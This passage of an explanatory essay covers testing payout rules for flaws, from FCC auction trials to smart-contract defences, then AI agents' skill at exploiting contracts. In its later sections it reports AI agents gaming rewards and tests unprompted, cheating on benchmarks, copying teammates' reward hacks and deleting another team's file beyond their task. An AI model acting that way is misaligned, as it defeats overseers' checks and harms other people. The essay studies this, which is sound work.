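Trials have changed designs as well as software. In *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, Banks, Olson and colleagues tested a package auction that consultants had designed for the FCC. It did better than the existing format when licences were worth more together than apart, but took much longer and was "not robust with respect to boundary cases". In 2004 the FCC asked the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt to test its own package auction design. They found it too complex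 and eventually devised a simpler one, which the FCC used for part of its 2008 sale.

Such trials cost little compared with what a spectrum auction raises. According to the University of Virginia, more than 300 students took part in the trials before the 2008 sale, which ran over six months. One regular participant told Nadin that he earned $140 in his best session. Even if every student had earned $300 in total, the payments would have come to about $90,000, before staff and software, compared with the $19.6 billion the auction raised.

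The low stakes are also the main weakness of laboratory trials. Chan, Laplagne and Appels (2003), in *The Role of Auctions in Allocating Public Resources*, warn that students have less to gain from manipulating the rules than a company does, and less time and advice. An auction that works in the laboratory may therefore fail with real bidders, so a trial that finds a fault is more convincing than one that finds none.

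Designers also have to act on what a trial finds. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* quotes Porter and Smith, who write that the bidding tactics that surprised the FCC in its early sales "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". Both are experimental economists and have some interest in making this point, but their account fits the cases of Balancer and PJM, where others had overlooked warnings.

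### Limiting the loss

Some cases will get past all of these checks, so designers can also limit how much a missed case costs. The simplest way is to cap the payout per point. If a $100 prize pot pays at most $1 per point, a lone player with one point receives $1 instead of $100. The cap applies only when the players score fewer than 100 points between them, so it doesn't affect an ordinary evening, when a point is worth 20 cents. It isn't complete protection, because a lone player who can score freely will keep going to 100 points and win the whole pot.

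A rate limit restricts how much money can leave in a given time. Suppose a pool holds $100 million and lets out at most $5 million an hour. An attacker who finds a flaw can still take money, but the operators have time to respond. But honest users face the same limit, and in a panic the people at the back of the queue may be stuck with the losses.

That time is more useful the sooner somebody notices the attack. According to Certora's timeline for 3 November 2025, the attacks on Balancer began at 9:45, Certora noticed them at 10:15, and it had identified the cause by 12:30. With the limit in the example, an attacker would have taken about $14 million by then. Trail of Bits recommends automated monitoring that alerts the right people quickly, but an alert helps only if they can act on it, as Balancer did by pausing some of its pools.

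Trail of Bits also recommends time locks, which delay a change so that people can examine it first. But a time lock can hold up a repair, as Compound's seven-day delay did.

A staged launch starts small and expands as the rule is shown to work. The FCC began in July 1994 with ten nationwide paging licences, partly to test and refine the auction design, according to Chan and colleagues. It sold 30 regional licences that autumn and then 99 much larger ones, which raised over $7 billion. McAfee and colleagues report that after the first sale it changed how it measured activity to account for the licences' different sizes. The earlier measure counted every licence equally, which had been harmless while the licences were few and similar.

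Starting small is less effective against an attacker who can wait. Someone who finds a flaw in a contract holding $10,000 may keep quiet until it holds $10 million. Some flaws depend on a change that comes after launch, as Balancer's did. The stages also have to happen in the right order, which Sonne Finance failed to ensure.

### Who gets to press pause?

Someone must have the power to order a pause. People who hold that code is law object that this brings back the trust smart contracts were meant to remove. That person might protect friends, give in to a government or lose the key to a thief. A pause can also hurt innocent users. If a lending service stops all transactions while prices are falling, borrowers can't add collateral and may lose what they have already posted when the service reopens. Even a careful intervention can go wrong, as the FCC's administrator found when removing one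 bid.

Supporters can reply that the power to stop payments is much smaller than the power to move money. A contract can let several people jointly halt new loans and trades while leaving repayments open, and end the halt automatically after a few days. Caps and rate limits need no decision at the time, though someone has to set them beforehand.

They can also point out that leaving out a pause doesn't keep people from intervening, as Berachain's validators and most of Ethereum's users have done. Users are arguably safer with a narrow power they can read about in advance than with a broad one that validators improvise under pressure. A critic could answer that people will use a pause more often if it is easy to trigger, while the difficulty of improvising keeps interventions rare.

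The reply is fairly strong for short, limited pauses. It is weaker for reversals, because they take back payments people have already received, and bystanders can lose out, as they did at Cronos. Thresholds fixed in advance, like those for cancelling US share trades, reduce discretion but don't remove the risk to bystanders.

### What the practices have found

The table compares the practices with the cases described so far. Some checks found the fault only after the benchmark or reward function was public, so those cases show that a check can detect the fault but not that it prevented one. The last column lists cases where the practice looks relevant but nobody has published evidence that it found the fault or would have.

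| Practice | Did find it | Would have found it, say the reviewers | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-value testing | None published | None | Compound's reward error; Truebit's overflow |
| Written invariants | None published | Balancer's rounding error, if the list had included share value (Certora) | Euler's missing check |
| Round-trip test | Profitable round trip in Balancer's ReCLAMM pool (Cantina) | Balancer's rounding error (Certora) | PJM's offsetting trades; StarCraft's shields |
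| Fuzzing | Rounding errors in Balancer's early code (Trail of Bits) | Rounding that a later update makes unsafe (Trail of Bits) | Hundred Finance; Bunni |
| Formal verification | None published; the 2022 proofs missed Balancer's error | Balancer's rounding error, with a stronger rule (Certora) | Euler's missing check |
| Mutation testing | None published | None | Compound's reward error |
| Do-nothing agent | τ-bench and WebArena, both after release | None | GenProg's empty list |
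| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | CVE-Bench, during development; SWE-Lancer and others, after release | None | Model judges that accept near-empty answers |
| Checks on reward functions | Seven driving rewards that preferred a crash, after publication (Knox and colleagues) | None | CoastRunners; the circling bicycle |
| Auction trials with paid people | Flawed FCC software in 1994; package auctions that were too complex or failed in boundary cases | None | New Zealand's tenders; Turkey's linked reserve price; MakerDAO's zero bids |

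## How good are AI systems at finding such cases?

A developer can ask an AI agent to look for flaws in a payout rule before launch, and an attacker can do the same afterwards. An agent may also come across a flaw in its own grader while working on something else and exploit it without being asked. Researchers therefore measure agents' ability to find flaws by telling them to look and counting how many they find. They measure agents' tendency to exploit flaws unprompted by giving them another task and counting how often they cheat.

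### Contracts that attackers had already robbed

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study that tested AI agents on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They ran the study partly through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. For each contract, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain, so that no real money moved, and gave an agent up to an hour to find a flaw and take money. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent made more than a trivial profit.

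With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together broke 207 of the 405 (51%) and took $550 million in simulated funds. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these attacks, so the researchers separately examined attacks that happened after the models' training data ended. Of the 34 contracts in that group, the three best models together broke 19. Claude Opus 4.5 did best individually, breaking 13 of the 20 it could fairly be tested on.

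Xiao and colleagues preferred to report dollars because two agents can break the same contract and take very different amounts. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. But two contracts supplied 92% of the value in the later group, so the dollar total mostly reflects how agents did on those two.

The set of 405 contracts excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys, but it still mixes payout errors with other code flaws, so the 51% doesn't measure success on boundary cases alone.

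### Two flaws that nobody had reported

The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $109 per flaw.

Both flaws caused a contract to pay the wrong party. In one contract, a function that was only supposed to estimate a user's reward also credited the user with tokens. It did this on ordinary inputs, so the flaw isn't a boundary case. The other contract shared trading fees with the creator of a token, but anybody could claim the fees if the creator had left the recipient's address blank. An empty field is a typical boundary case, although Xiao and colleagues classify the flaw as an access control problem because the contract didn't check who was claiming the fees.

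The agents found two flaws in 2,849 contracts. Nobody knows how many there were to find, so this could mean that few of the contracts had a profitable flaw or that the agents missed most of them.

### From finding a flaw to taking the money

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 audits, which the company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them or exploit them on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws, and when asked to list them, they sometimes stopped after the first one. Unlike an agent trying to empty a contract, which can check the balance to see whether it has finished, an agent writing an audit has no signal that its work is complete.

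OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed some of the flaws the benchmark rates "high" and concluded that at least four can't be exploited. One relied on a number wrapping around below zero, which the contract's version of Solidity prevents. An agent that rightly ignored it would lose a point. OpenZeppelin also warned that the models' training data probably included many of the audit reports. The company sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest, but other programmers can check its claims about the code.

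To avoid testing models on attacks they might have seen in training, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real attacks that took place after every model's release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 cases, none of the 110 attempts succeeded. Agents handled familiar patterns such as missing access controls and overflows well, but the researchers concluded that agents could not replace human judgment. Two of the three researchers had ties to BlockSec, a security company.

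Those experiments ended in early March 2026. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 12 contracts that were attacked after the training data cutoff of Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million.

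One of the 12 was Truebit's overflow error, which only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited. This is good evidence that a model can find a boundary case in a payout rule without having read about it, although this type of flaw is well known.

The rise from none of 110 to 12 of 12 within three months exaggerates the progress because the second test was easier. Peng and colleagues made agents fetch the contract's current state and obtain the tokens they needed. In the original version of Anthropic's test, agents received the source code and balances at the start, along with a million units of the blockchain's currency. Mythos Preview also had eight attempts at each contract. It was a much stronger model too, but the two studies don't separate the effect of the model from that of the easier conditions.

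### How agents compare with auditors

The newest results come from the audit firm Dedaub. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a test from autumn 2026 in which AI agents audited eight projects without seeing the firm's earlier reports on them. The firm's auditors had found 61 serious bugs in those projects.

| Severity | Found by auditors | Also found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
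| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

In the six Solidity projects, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June. Across all eight projects, the agents found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, none of them critical. A single request to a leading model cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. The most elaborate system found more bugs but cost about $756.

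Mansouri says the bugs agents miss tend to be in accounting, business logic and a project's own specification, which is where most payout errors would be. Dedaub would lose business if AI could do the whole job, but other researchers describe similar weaknesses. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) explains how a language model can miss a rounding flaw by checking a general rule, such as whether the code divides before it multiplies, and overlooking which way a particular pool needs to round. A model can also be given the right method and fail to follow all the steps.

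Models may miss some cases partly because of the tools built around them. According to *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026), existing tools mostly use language models to judge suspicious code that fixed rules have already picked out. In those tools, a flaw the rules don't recognise never reaches the model.

Human auditors may be strongest where agents are weak, since Zhang and colleagues found signs that audits remove accounting errors particularly well. Dedaub's test compared people and AI working separately, so it doesn't show how many bugs they would find together. None of these studies covers auctions or electricity tariffs, where an agent would have to predict how other participants respond.

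### More capable agents and flawed rewards

In all of these tests, the researchers told the agents to look for flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents that had no such instruction. They trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings and varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger models or training them for longer. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task. In some cases the change was abrupt. Agents up to a certain size behaved acceptably, and larger ones used a different strategy.

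In one setting, a motorway with a slip road, the reward was the average speed of all cars. Larger agents learned to hold cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars travel at 45 mph when they let each other merge. If one car stops on the slip road and the other 19 go at 60 mph, the average rises to 57 mph even though the stopped car never arrives.

The switch can be abrupt, so a designer who tests a reward function on small models may get no warning. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models, which learn from internet text before any reinforcement learning, still have this problem and can make it worse.

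### Two tests of how often agents cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating in nine current agents across ten kinds of task. The instructions make clear that the agent should do the work itself, but its files contain a clue that leads to the answer. In one task, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while another file contains the coordinates. The agent is cheating if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the clue.

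Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate, at 11%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, at 78%. The rates behind these averages vary widely. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories but did so in 62% of attempts at mathematical research. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of attempts with its developer's software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative. Reminding agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably stop it.

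Phan and colleagues also ran two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on matching examples from four of the tasks. The older models found fewer of the clues than newer models, and cheated less often even when they found one. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues saw, but with exceptions. For instance, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of creative writing attempts, compared with 35% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

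In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a second set of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The scenarios are private so that developers can't train on them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An agent that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others would average 0.8%.

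| Model | CheatBench, September 2026 | Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra; later GPT-6.2 Astra | 47% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol; later GPT-6.2 Sol | 72% | 1.1% |

### Why the rankings differ

Opus 5.5 cheated least in CheatBench, but four OpenAI models did better than it did in Gray Swan's test. The simplest explanation is that Gray Swan tested newer versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, in which case the two tests' results for its models are consistent.

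The tasks also differ in difficulty. CheatBench gives agents very hard tasks, such as proving an open conjecture, so an honest attempt will often fail. Gray Swan's tasks are more ordinary, so agents have less reason to look for a way to avoid the work.

The tests also count different things as cheating. In most of CheatBench's categories, it means seeking a hidden answer or other forbidden help. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent that looked up answers but was careful with other people's files would do better in Gray Swan's test than in CheatBench.

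Some of the differences may mean very little. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap places at the bottom, but they are only three percentage points apart on CheatBench.

### Opportunities that nobody planted

Researchers plant opportunities to cheat because cheating is otherwise hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that the usual alternative is to have people or language models read what the agent did, and that both can be unreliable. If the researchers hid the answer themselves, a program can check whether the agent opened it.

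Such a test covers only shortcuts the researchers already know about. When an agent in NetHack made itself hallucinate to "find" the Oracle, it exploited a flaw in the reward function that nobody had known about. Discovering such a flaw takes more ability than following a clue in a log file. An agent that exploits one may also be breaking no rule it could recognise, because the flaw can look like a legitimate way to earn the reward. A model that leaves planted answers alone might therefore still exploit an undiscovered boundary case. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

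Tests designed for another purpose come closer to measuring this ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a language model search the records of its evaluations for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. Every frontier model tested tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, since the model reading the records may have missed some cases. It also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find more damaging and harder-to-spot ways of cheating.

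AI models have found flaws that nobody planted, at least in computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, after AISI switched off their safeguards, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberate way in. Networks differ from payout rules, but the result weakens the argument that models can find only planted flaws.

Exploits may also spread from one agent to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An operator who catches the first agent therefore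 also needs to fix the grader or hide that agent's work from the others.

### Does the search favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders can run the same search before launch, and at $1.22 per contract it costs far less than an audit. They can also have agents check a grader. OpenAI did this with EVMbench, using automated agents to review the tasks and also trying to cheat the graders itself.

Mansouri notes that someone hunting for rewards needs only one serious bug in any project, while an auditor tries to find every bug in a particular one. If a contract has three flaws and an agent has an independent 45% chance of finding each, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one but only a 9% chance of finding all three.

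Those figures overstate the defender's disadvantage because they are calculated as if every search were independent. An attacker with the same agent would tend to find the same flaws, which a careful developer will already have fixed. An attacker with a newer agent does better. The typical agent in Dedaub's test found almost twice as many bugs in autumn as in June, so a contract that passed a search in June could have failed one a few months later.

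By then it may be too late to change the code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) adds that a contract's owners may be anonymous and have no channel for reports. Xiao and colleagues had this problem with both of the new flaws they found. The developers of one contract didn't reply, and an outsider rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other. Four days after their agent found that flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

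Graders, auctions and exchange rules are easier to defend than contracts that nobody can repair, because their operators can change them. AI developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do by restricting Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar strength to be widely available within six to twelve months, so the head start would be short. It would help contracts that haven't launched yet more than those that can't be repaired.

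A proof would protect a contract for longer, because it holds however good the attacker's model is. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

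A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, as with Certora's work on Balancer. One proof in the Theorem project shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program that pays the wrong person could still satisfy that property. If proofs were easier to produce, developers could check many more properties, including round trips and the value of a share. This should help most with the kinds of failure that people have already learned to describe.
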